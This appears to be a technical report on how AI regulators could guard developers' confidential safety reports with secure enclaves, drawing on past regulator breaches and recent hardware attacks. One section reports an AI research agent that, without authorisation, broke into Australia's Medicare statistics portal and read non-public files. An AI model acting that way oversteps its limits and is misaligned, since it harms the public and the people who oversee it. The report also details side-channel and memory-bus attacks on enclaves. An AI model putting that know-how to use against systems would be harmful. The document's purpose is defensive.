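Suppose the Commission is preparing to fine company A, and its file includes company B's Model Report for comparison. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, company A can ask for access to the file. Company A's staff receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom company A hires and names in advance, normally see every document without redactions. Company B's test results could therefore reach people who work for its rival.

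These outsiders must sign terms of disclosure. They can't be employees of company A, pass anything to people who haven't signed, or use the documents for other purposes. If they join company A or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends, they have to tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation doesn't forbid the move, although they may still remember what they read.

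In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold or redact a document even from the outside experts if the likely harm to company B outweighs company A's right to defend itself. The Commission does not give access to its internal documents, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement.

Under Article 9, the Commission can require company B to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If company B does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also reject a claim when there is an overriding interest in disclosure. Company B then has one week to object. If it objects, the Commission may still issue a decision and release the information a week or more later. Developers would be wise to prepare a redacted version of each report when they file it.

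An EU enclave that released only totals could not meet these duties. Its release rule must also let it open a full document when the Commission has signed a decision identifying the document and the people who may read it. The regulation lets the Commission choose the technical means, including showing documents only at its own premises. The experts could read them there on screens connected to the enclave, with no downloads and a record of every page they open.

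### Copies for other agencies and the public

California law allows incident reports and employees' warnings to be passed to other parts of government, but that permission doesn't mention the quarterly summaries on internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish those assessments, but legislators made them confidential to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

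Employees' warnings, like the other reports, are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires a law that limits access to officials' records to include findings that justify the limit, and according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the bill includes them. An exemption lets an agency refuse a request from a journalist or a rival, but generally doesn't stop the agency from choosing to release the document. This exemption also applies only to the California Public Records Act. A copy held by a federal agency comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, and a copy held by California's Legislature comes under a separate open-records law.

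If Cal OES sends another agency a report as an ordinary file, its enclave can't control what that agency does with it. Cal OES could instead give the agency's officials logins to its own enclave, or release the report only to an enclave that runs an approved program with an equally strict release rule. Often an answer to one question would be enough, such as whether any developer has reported a certain kind of attack this month.

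Agencies that publish totals also need to coordinate. If California announces 60 incidents at three developers and a federal agency announces 42 at two of them, anyone can subtract to find the third developer's count, 18, even though each agency's release rule worked as designed.

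## Which breaches and insider leaks an enclave would have stopped

Intruders have broken into the systems of regulators and other agencies several times in the past decade. Public records of five cases give enough detail to test the design described so far, in which an enclave receives reports, a key service controls who can decrypt them, and a release rule limits what comes out. How much the enclave would have helped depends mostly on whether the intruder attacked a server, logged in as a staff member, or read copies in email.

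### Attacks on servers

Companies file their accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can upload a test filing first, which often contains the real figures. In January 2019, prosecutors charged two Ukrainian men over the theft of thousands of these test filings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, the conspiracy ran from February 2016 to March 2017, and the men used phishing, malware and directory traversal, a trick that makes a web server return files from folders it should keep private.

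In one instance, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016. Six minutes later the thieves had a copy on a server in Lithuania, and at 3:42 an accomplice started buying the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and the accomplice made more than $270,000. CyberScoop's *Two Ukrainians charged with hacking into SEC’s EDGAR database* puts the total profit at $4.1 million or more, from trades ahead of at least 157 earnings releases. The SEC's chairman did not learn of the intrusion until August 2017 and disclosed it to the public the next month, according to ThinkAdvisor (2019).

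With an enclave, the stored filings would have been encrypted, so the thieves would have gained nothing useful by tricking a web server into returning one. They would have had to take over the intake program itself, which in the Cal OES design would have exposed only the reports that arrived afterwards. That limit is a large improvement for most secrets, but it would have helped less here because these thieves had no use for old filings. A filing six minutes old was worth $270,000 to them. An enclave would therefore have reduced the theft. It might have prevented it altogether if directory traversal was the only method that reached the filings, but the prosecutors' announcement lists the three methods together, so we can't tell whether it was.

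The SEC could also have avoided much of the harm by telling companies to use made-up figures in their tests. An AI regulator whose portal allows practice uploads should do the same.

In January 2024, an intruder got into a system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. High-risk chemical plants had used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to report which chemicals they held, where their security was weak and how they guarded against attack. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intrusion lasted from 23 to 26 January. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti network device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder got past the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted everything in the tool, and the intruder had no access to the keys.

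An enclave would have made no difference here, because ordinary encryption with well-separated keys was enough. It would have mattered if the intruder had moved on to the server running the tool while staff were using the data.

A key service might also have shortened the list of people to warn. CISA wrote to the affected plants on 20 June, five months after the intrusion, because it could not rule out that someone had seen their files (CISA, 2024). With a reliable log of every key release, CISA could have checked whether any program had held the key to a particular plant's file during those four days. Earlier deletion would have shortened the list too, because the people entitled to identity protection included workers whose details the plants had submitted for terrorist vetting as long ago as December 2015.

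In the Australian case, the intruder was an AI agent inside OpenAI that nobody had told to break in. It was researching medical spending on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Australia's public health insurance.

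The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. OpenAI says the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records of individual patients. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the agent had accessed non-public files, and calls the incident the first publicly disclosed case of its kind on a government website.

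If the whole portal had run inside one enclave, the agent's instructions would have run there too, with the same access to decrypted data as the portal's own program. It would be better to run the public interface on a separate machine and keep the non-public data in an enclave that accepts only a fixed list of queries. The agent could still have read the interface's program files, which, according to OpenAI, made up much of what it saw. If the regulator publishes its source code, those files don't need to be secret, except for any passwords in a settings file. So an enclave would have changed little about this incident, but separating the interface from the data could have stopped a more persistent intruder from going further.

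The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls for less legacy technology and fewer systems that face the internet. A portal for AI developers has so few legitimate users that it could refuse every connection from a computer it hasn't registered in advance. California also accepts incident reports from the public, so it would need a separate public form on a machine with no route to the archive.

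The public accounts of these cases mention no stolen backups, which ordinary disk encryption would protect as well as an enclave does.

### A stolen staff login

In late 2020, intruders stole documents on COVID-19 vaccines and medicines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was then assessing Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. The EMA found that the breach was limited to one computer application. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a database of cyber incidents, describes how they got in:

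1. The intruders emailed selected employees, posing as colleagues. The emails installed malware that let them read the agency's mail.
2. In that mail they found a file meant for a new user. It contained the token that links a phone to an account for two-step login.
3. They linked their own device to the account.
4. They logged in to the internal network, unnoticed, for more than a month.

This account relies on unnamed sources cited by the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. Reuters (2021) reported that the same sources blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies.

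An enclave that shows full documents to authorised staff would have made no difference, because the login and second factor were both valid and the enclave would have opened the files. A stricter rule that released only answers to approved questions would have reduced the theft, but people who assess a vaccine have to read the application, just as officials at Cal OES have to read incident reports. Having new staff collect a physical security key in person would have been much cheaper and would probably have worked better, because there would have been no token in the mail to steal.

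According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the EMA warned that the intruders had also altered some of its internal emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A developer whose Model Report leaked in doctored form could prove the forgery by showing the signed original, but it may still want to keep the original secret. Screenshots of internal emails usually have no signature to check.

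### Copies in email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks. In a letter, the OCC (2025) told their chief executives that an intruder had read staff email through a service account (one used by software, not a person) with administrator rights. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity on 11 February 2025 and the OCC shut the account down the next day, but the intruder had had access since May 2023. Banking Dive reported that the breach involved more than 100 email accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, including those of senior deputy comptrollers. The emails contained what the OCC called "highly sensitive information" on banks' financial condition. When it announced the breach, the OCC (2025) blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

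The OCC already had two systems for exchanging supervisory files with banks, and the outside investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond email. Putting those two systems in enclaves would therefore have made no difference. Moving the mail server into an enclave wouldn't have helped either, because that would have hidden the mail only from the host, and the service account got it from the mail program, which treated the requests as legitimate. End-to-end encryption could have kept the contents of the messages from the service account if the keys stayed on the staff's own devices.

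An enclave could have reduced the loss only by changing how people worked. If examiners could view reports on screen but not download them, there would be fewer attachments to steal. But they would still email each other about what they had read, and a two-line email can contain the most sensitive fact in a 100-page report. The enclave should therefore include a place to write comments and draft memos, and that place has to be about as convenient as email or people won't use it.

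Email was also a weak point in the Australian case. OpenAI reported the flaw on 10 September, almost three months after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. ABC News later obtained the email. Until staff fixed the flaw, anyone with access to that inbox could have learned that a government server would run a stranger's instructions.

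### What insiders can still do

An insider doesn't have to steal a login. Four ordinary measures limit what one person can do with a legitimate one.

- **Separate duties** means that nobody holds two powers that together give access to the reports.
- **Two-person approval** means that the enclave carries out certain requests only after two named people have agreed.
- **Rate limits** cap how many documents an account or a department can open in a given time.
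- **A tamper-evident log** records who opened what, in a form that nobody can quietly edit.

A simple way to build such a log is to chain its entries with hashes, as the hardware does with pieces of software when it measures an enclave. Suppose entry 7 records that an analyst opened a report at 2 a.m. If an administrator deletes that entry, the hash stored with entry 8 no longer matches, because it also covered entry 7. The administrator could recalculate every later hash to hide the deletion, so somebody outside the agency has to keep a recent hash for comparison. The enclave should write the entry before it displays the page, so that an analyst can't read the page and then interrupt the recording.

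The table compares these measures with encryption and enclaves. It omits separation of duties because that determines which powers an insider has in the first place. A dash means little or no effect.

| Threat | Disk encryption | Enclave with key release | Rate limits | Two-person approval | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a disk or backup | Stops it | Stops it | – | – | – |
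| Administrator or intruder on the server, outside the enclave | – | Stops reading but not deletion | – | – | Reveals deletion |
| Flaw in the enclave's program | – | Exposes only what that program can decrypt | Reduce the loss if the key service enforces them | – | Reveals unusual key requests |
| Thief with an analyst's login | – | Enforces the release rule | Reduce the loss | Stops a thief with only one login | Shows which account to close |
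| Analyst who leaks | – | Enforces the release rule | Reduce the loss | Stops requests with no good reason | Narrows down the suspects |
| Official who changes the rules | – | – | – | Stops one person acting alone | Reveals the change |
| Copies in email | – | – | – | – | – |
| Leak by the developer's employee | – | – | – | – | Helps to clear the regulator's staff |

A **database administrator** who can't decrypt any reports may still be able to create user accounts. The administrator could then set up a new "analyst" account, log in and read the archive without breaking any of the cryptography. To prevent this, the person who runs the database must not manage accounts, and a second official must approve every new account. The administrator can still delete reports or restore an old copy of the database. The counters and receipts described earlier reveal this, but recovering the reports requires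 a second copy under a different administrator.

A **cloud technician** who works remotely can switch the enclave off and see when reports arrive, but can't read them. Someone with physical access to the hardware can do more. The risk also grows when one contractor runs both the machines and the software on them. A contractor managed the OCC's email system, and the agency tightened its oversight after the breach. A regulator should hire different firms for the two jobs. It can also ask for advance notice of maintenance and investigate any shutdown that doesn't match the schedule.

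No enclave can stop an analyst who is allowed to read a report from remembering it or photographing the screen, but rate limits slow down wholesale copying. Suppose five developers file quarterly for three years, which makes 60 summaries, and each account may open three a week. A thief with one login would need 20 weeks to copy them all. The EMA's intruders, who were inside for a little over a month, would have got about 15. The OCC's intruder, who stayed for 21 months and had over 100 accounts, could have copied all 60 in the first week. The limit therefore has to cover the whole department as well as each account, and reaching it should set off an alarm that someone answers.

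Two-person approval for each full document is stronger, because a thief needs a second login or a plausible reason. But it slows down urgent cases, and an official who gets 40 requests a day will stop reading them. It probably works best for rare requests, such as opening a report from a company that the analyst doesn't supervise.

Financial firms want similar controls. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from the US securities industry's trade association, recommends giving access only to examiners with a demonstrable need to know, recording what they view, and restricting copying, downloading and printing. Regulators don't always have such controls. After a breach in 2023, an inspector general found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacked controls to limit access to confidential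 supervisory information, according to a letter from four trade groups published by SIFMA (2025). The bureau also had no guidance on what should happen to the employees responsible.

An **official with authority over the release rule** can't change it alone if an outside trustee must approve new software, as described earlier. But the enclave also needs a list of analysts and the companies each one supervises. That list changes whenever someone joins or leaves, so it will probably be kept outside the measured program. An official who controls the list can give a friend access to everything without changing the software. The enclave should accept a new list only with two signatures, one from someone who doesn't report to that official.

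An **employee of the developer** can leak the report before the regulator receives it. The EDGAR case shows that thieves may target more than one holder of the same secret. One of the two men had already faced charges over the theft of unpublished press releases from three newswire companies, which held much the same earnings news as the SEC. The developer needs the same measures in its own offices, including a rule that two people sign each report, so that one employee can't file a false one.

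When a report leaks, the developer and the regulator may blame each other. If the regulator's log shows that nobody has opened the report since it arrived, suspicion shifts to the developer. The developer can also vary a few words that don't affect the meaning between the copy it files and the copies it keeps. A leaked passage then points to the copy it came from, unless the leaker paraphrased it.

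### What the banks did after the OCC breach

A leak can also make companies less willing to report. The OCC publicly disclosed an incident in February 2025, but many of its banks did not know of the breach until press reports in April, according to Sagalow (2025). Within days, JPMorgan Chase and BNY had paused electronic sharing with the agency, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi kept sharing because it did not usually email classified information. Advisers discussed going back to paper and flash drives.

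In June 2025, the four trade groups told the Treasury Secretary that firms had disconnected from the OCC, as they would from any supplier with a security problem. Some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels. The groups wanted firms to keep sensitive data on their own systems, where regulators could come and read it. They also wanted regulators to notify them of any breach within 72 hours, and pointed out that regulators give banks only 36 hours to report their own incidents.

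The regulators conceded much of this in July 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) said examiners from three agencies could review the most sensitive material on site and keep it off agency systems. The agencies also promised to notify banks within 72 hours of discovering a material breach, unless the law prevents it. Bank managers propose which documents count as highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives the examples of network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which a firm hires people to attack its own systems.

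SIFMA goes further in its framework from the same month. It notes that some institutions give only oral briefings on their most sensitive matters or decline to provide certain files, and it argues that penetration-test and red-team results should not leave the firm at all. The closest equivalents in AI are the results of dangerous-capability tests and of attacks on safeguards, which are the results a regulator needs most.

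The trade groups had reasons besides security to want this. In their letter, they also complained of about 100 requests for information before each examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and the breach gave them a new argument for fewer requests. The pauses by individual banks are better evidence of real alarm, because they came quickly and made the banks' own dealings with the OCC harder. Still, the banks mostly changed how they shared information, and they remained under examination. An AI developer that reports to the US government voluntarily could stop altogether, so a similar breach might do the government more harm.

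If regulators reviewed AI reports on-site at the developer's office, they would have no copies to lose. But the developer could see which pages the inspectors open and guess what they suspect. It could also alter a report later, although the regulator could detect this by keeping a hash of the original. Comparing five developers' reports would require bringing them together somewhere, and none of the five is likely to accept a rival's office. An enclave could do the comparison without leaving readable copies on the regulator's disks.

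## Software attacks and side channels

None of those intruders had to get past an enclave. An intruder who did would probably take over the host first, then attack the enclave using only software. A dishonest cloud technician with administrator rights would not need to take over the host.

Some software attacks use a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing or memory-access patterns that reveals protected data. Careful programming can often remove the signal. Other attacks break the protection itself and let the host read the enclave's memory directly. Programmers can't prevent these attacks in their own code, so the regulator has to wait for a fix from the chipmaker.

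### Page patterns and shared caches

The host can see which 4,096-byte pages an enclave uses. Shared caches reveal finer detail because they store data in 64-byte lines. When the enclave's data pushes an attacker's data out of a shared cache, the attacker's next access to that data must go to slower memory, and the delay shows roughly which line the enclave used. The attacker only has to run a program on the same processor, so both the host and other customers of the same cloud could try this.

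Suppose the intake program converts text by looking up each letter in a table of 256 entries, 8 bytes each. The table fills 32 cache lines, with 8 entries per line. An attacker who can see which line each lookup uses can narrow the letter down to eight candidates, which may be enough to guess many words. The program can prevent this by reading the whole table every time, or by calculating the result without a table.

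Renting a whole physical machine prevents other customers from sharing its caches, but the host can always share them by running its own software on the machine.

### Interrupting the enclave after each instruction

A hypervisor regularly interrupts virtual machines so that others can run. In an attack called single-stepping, a hostile hypervisor can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction, count the instructions, and check the page and cache signals each time.

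Suppose the analysis program compares each company's risk rating with the word HIGH, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference.

| Rating in the report | Letters compared |
|---|---|
| LOW | 1 |
| MEDIUM | 1 |
| HIGH | 4 |
| CRITICAL | 1 |

A host that counts the steps learns which companies reported a high rating. Constant-time code prevents this by doing the same work whatever the data. Here it would pad every rating to eight characters, compare all eight, and combine the differences:

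d = (a₁ ⊕ b₁) | (a₂ ⊕ b₂) | … | (a₈ ⊕ b₈)

The characters of the two words are a₁ to a₈ and b₁ to b₈, written as binary numbers. The operation ⊕ gives zero only if two characters are equal, and | (bitwise "or") gives zero only if everything it combines is zero. The result d is therefore zero only when the words match, and the program always makes eight comparisons.

Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into the TDX module, but *TDXdown* (2024) and *TDXploit* (2025) both single-stepped TDX despite it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites both, along with other attacks that measured timing or power use. Power readings are also a risk on AMD processors, where an attack called PowerHook used the readings available to software to extract bytes of an encryption key. AMD calls PowerHook another way to exploit known vulnerabilities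 and points to a supported setting as the defence for SEV-SNP.

Interrupts can also change what a program does. In the Heckler attack of 2024, a malicious hypervisor injected interrupts into confidential virtual machines to alter their data and the order in which their code ran. According to SecurityWeek, the attack targeted both SEV-SNP and TDX. The operating system inside the enclave can defend itself by rejecting unexpected interrupts.

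### Comparing ciphertexts

On an SEV-SNP machine, constant-time code can still leak secrets through the repeated ciphertexts described earlier if the operator hasn't turned on ciphertext hiding. If the program above stores d in memory, every match writes a zero to the same address and produces the same ciphertext. The host can pick out the matches even though the program takes the same number of steps each time. Li and colleagues broke constant-time cryptography on AMD processors through this channel in *CIPHERLEAKS* (2021). *CipherSteal*, a later attack, targets the inputs of neural networks that run in TEEs, which matters if a regulator has an AI model read the reports.

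*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a hypervisor could test guesses about the contents of encrypted pages by moving the pages in memory and comparing the resulting ciphertexts. The researchers recovered kernel memory, keys and passwords. Ciphertext hiding blocks this kind of comparison. Developers should refuse to send reports to an AMD machine with the feature turned off.

### Data left behind in the processor

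When a processor discards work that it did in advance, traces of the data can remain in the caches, where transient-execution attacks read them.

Foreshadow, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known attack on enclaves. It read data from SGX enclaves, including the one Intel used to sign attestation reports, which let the researchers extract a machine's attestation key. To protect users' privacy, SGX at the time hid which machine had signed a report, so one stolen key cast doubt on reports from every SGX machine. Intel had to distribute processor updates and issue new attestation keys to patched machines.

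*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, shows that AMD processors had a related weakness in 2026. A hostile hypervisor could recover parts of a confidential virtual machine's saved state from a cache. The team extracted register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they had changed the victim's operating system to pause at the right moment, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team argues that a real attacker could get the same result by single-stepping. In the Cal OES design, the archive private key would be the worst secret to lose this way.

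The TDX module has had similar flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one that could let a malicious virtual machine read the module's secret memory one bit at a time. Another required a malicious host and could disclose a limited amount of information. Intel issued an advisory for each.

### Corrupting the protection as it starts

The most serious recent attacks on AMD processors interfere with SEV-SNP while the machine is setting it up. A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. The AMD Secure Processor uses this network to fill in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, as untrusted, but both can change some of the network's settings. If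 they interfere with the Secure Processor's traffic, the machine can start normally but with incomplete protection.

Schlüter and Shinde (2025) corrupted the table at start-up in an attack called RMPocalypse, which affected every AMD generation with SEV-SNP. In 2026, their group at ETH Zurich published four attacks, which it calls interconnect corruption attacks (XCA), that work through the internal network.

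| Attack | What the attacker must control | Affected processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, on AMD's list of fixes | Severity 5.9 out of 10; fixes in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Two flaws, severity 8.5 and 5.9; fixes in November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Severity 4.0; fixes in November and December 2025 |
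| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Confirmed on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Secure Processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

(Zen 3, 4 and 5 are successive AMD designs. The EPYC 7003 series uses Zen 3, the 8004 and 9004 series use Zen 4, and the 9005 series uses Zen 5. The dates are for the main server chips, and AMD fixed the embedded versions later.)

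All four attacks let the host turn on a debugging mode that the virtual machine's owner had forbidden, then read and change the machine's memory. FABRICKED (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), BreakFAST and Mior also forged attestation reports. In the Mior tests, a malicious virtual machine received genuinely signed reports that carried a harmless machine's measurement.

The attacks are reliable. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026) both report a 100% success rate, and Mior's debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* plays down Staleus because it depends on a race condition, which requires exact timing, but this is not much of an obstacle when the attack succeeds every time. AMD's score also counts only a loss of integrity, although the researchers could read the victim's memory as well as change it.

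XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only. That description is fair even though the attack uses a graphics card, because many cloud servers already contain one and the host can control it remotely. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

Forged reports would do more damage to the Cal OES archive than the debugging mode. Debugging would let the host read whatever the analysis enclave had open, while a forged report would let the host run its own program under the approved program's measurement and request every file key from the key service. The signatures, nonce and measurement would all pass, and the chip would be on the list of approved machines because it is the regulator's own. Only the firmware version could reveal the problem, and only once AMD had issued a fix. A daily limit on file keys would reduce the loss. The regulator could also run the key service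 on another manufacturer's processor, so that one flaw did not expose both the summaries and the archive private key.

It is unclear whether Intel's TDX is safer. Staleus does not apply to it, because TDX does not rely on a separate security processor, but XCA leaves open whether an attack like BreakFAST could work there. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's check of the internal network but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that TDX is secure. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November 2026, some of which have no fix yet.

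A host can also attack a virtual machine by changing a single processor setting after the machine has started. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) used this method to corrupt the stack pointer, a register that keeps track of a program's working data. SecurityWeek reports that they reconstructed a private key, bypassed password checks and ran their own code with the highest privileges inside the virtual machine. AMD has released fixes.

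### What a host could learn about a report

If a Cal OES analyst searches an archive of 60 summaries for the phrase "sandbox escape", a host that can't break the encryption could still learn a good deal from side channels.

The encrypted summaries are on the host's disk, so the host sees which ones the enclave fetches. If analysts open one company's last four summaries on the morning after an accident, the host can guess whom they are investigating. The enclave could hide its choice by fetching the whole archive every time. With 60 summaries padded to 10 MB each, it would fetch 600 MB, which takes a few seconds. This would be impractical for a bank with millions of records, but an AI regulator has few enough reports to do it. The enclave still needs file keys only for the summaries it will open, and if all its key requests are the same size, the host can't tell which summary each one is for.

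Padding uploads hides their size from the host only if the enclave also stores each file at its padded length. Otherwise, a host that sees one company's quarterly summary grow from 2 MB to 9 MB can guess that the company found something that needed a long explanation.

The time that a search takes can reveal the number of matches. Suppose the program spends 2 milliseconds on each summary and another 5 preparing an extract from each one that contains the phrase. With k matches, the search takes

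t = 60 × 2 + 5k milliseconds

A host that measures a search at 135 milliseconds can infer that three summaries matched (k = 3). If it single-steps the program and has the order of the files, it can also identify which three. The remedy is to prepare an extract from every summary and discard the unneeded ones, so that each search does 420 milliseconds of work. Holding back every answer until 10 seconds have passed is simpler, but it hides the number of matches only from someone watching the network, because the host can detect when the enclave stops working.

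These remedies suit a small program that searches, compares and counts, but they are much harder to apply to software that opens PDF files or to an ordinary database, because both skip unnecessary work. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by accepting only plain text in a fixed format. For software that nobody can rewrite, *Obelix* (2025) proposes hiding side channels through dynamic obfuscation, which disguises what a program does while it runs.

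### Patches and version numbers

A patch for a processor flaw reaches the regulator's machine in stages:

1. Researchers report the flaw, and the chipmaker writes a fix.
2. The chipmaker gives the fix to server makers, who build it into a BIOS update.
3. The host installs the update and restarts the machine.
4. The machine's attestation reports show a higher version number.
5. The verifier raises the lowest version it accepts.

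An unpatched machine passes the version check until the verifier requires the patched firmware. The XCA team told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025. AMD gave server makers the fixes between 26 November and 15 December, and the attack stayed secret until 12 May 2026. A verifier that always required the newest firmware could have rejected unpatched machines about five months before the attack became public, while one that waited for a public warning would have accepted them throughout that period.

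Researchers published the Mior attack in November 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware update only in December, according to The Hacker News. A host that waits for its server maker's update may therefore be exposed for weeks after the details become public.

The verifier also has to check more than one version number. For the EPYC 9005 series, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) requires at least version 5 of one firmware component to rule out Fabricked, and AMD (2026) requires at least version 2 of a different component to rule out BreakFAST. On the older 7003 series, the verifier must also check a separate flag. The lists of affected chips can change too. In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5 to the list for a flaw that Google had reported.

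Some fixes don't show up in the firmware version. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that three side-channel flaws in AMD's newest server chips require customers to patch the operating system inside each virtual machine, then stop the machine and start it again. A verifier can confirm this only if the measurement covers the operating system.

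*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on the EPYC 7003 series that extracts the secret seed from which AMD derives each chip's signing keys. An attacker with the seed can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, so the verifier can't rely on the version check. Updating the firmware later would not make a stolen seed secret again, and the verifier can't tell from a report whether anyone has stolen it. Regulators should probably not use this series for confidential reports.

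On other processors, the regulator has to decide how long an unpatched machine may keep receiving reports. A strict verifier rejects the machine the day a fix is released, which may leave a developer facing a 24-hour deadline with nowhere to send an incident report. A second intake enclave on a different manufacturer's processor would make the strict rule practical, because the two processors are unlikely to need urgent patches on the same day. If a machine ran with a flaw that exposed its memory, the regulator should also replace any keys the machine held, because an attacker who stole them before the patch could still use them.

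### What chipmakers leave out of their promises

AMD treats the XCA attacks as flaws in SEV-SNP and has fixed or is fixing them, but it doesn't promise to fix ordinary side channels. Besides the page faults mentioned earlier, it excludes traditional cache attacks, according to its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. Intel's guide for SGX programmers likewise makes them responsible for defending against side channels. AMD also excludes attacks that require physical access, and declined to fix one for that reason in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers a fix for another physical attack, even though it describes that attack as out of scope.

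Chipmakers have a reasonable case for leaving side-channel defenses to programmers. Sharing caches makes processors fast, and the programmer can identify which of a program's actions depend on secrets, while the chip can't. However, chipmakers sell confidential virtual machines on the promise that customers can run existing software unchanged, and hardly any existing software outside cryptography is constant-time. Customers who run such software unchanged therefore usually have no protection against the attacks that chipmakers exclude. This is a bigger problem for a regulator that moves its whole document system into an enclave than for one that commissions a small program for the purpose.

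Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws matter. The standard scoring system gives a lower score to attacks that require administrator rights, because an administrator can read everything on an ordinary server anyway, but a regulator uses an enclave to keep administrators out. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* scores StackWarp at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the scale and 4.6 on a newer one, although the attack recovered a private key. SecurityWeek considers such an attack unlikely in practice. That is probably right for most cloud customers, but a foreign intelligence service might make the effort to attack an archive with every leading AI developer's test results. The regulator should treat any flaw that lets the host read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation reports as critical, whatever its score.

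## Physical attacks and the choice of who hosts the machine

Someone who can open the server can attack its memory directly, without a flaw in the firmware. Main memory sits on removable modules, and everything the processor writes there travels over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or interfere with the traffic. The access rules that keep the host's software out of an enclave's pages are enforced inside the processor, so they don't stop a device outside it. The only remaining protection is memory encryption, and server designs use a form that produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address, and that can't detect when old data has been put back.

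Even perfect encryption of the data would not hide the memory addresses that the processor sends over the bus unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded these addresses and worked out in fine detail which parts of memory an enclave was using. The usual estimate for such equipment was then about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated in *TEE.fail* (2026).

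### Three attacks in autumn 2025

Two university teams published three attacks within about a month. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and the newest servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the device does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects protected addresses | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified attestation on SEV-SNP |
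| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertexts | Extracted an SGX signing key and forged attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertexts | Extracted attestation keys on SGX and TDX, and a program's signing key on SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM behaves like ordinary wiring while the machine starts, so the start-up checks find nothing. According to The Hacker News (2025), a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD used software to fix BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

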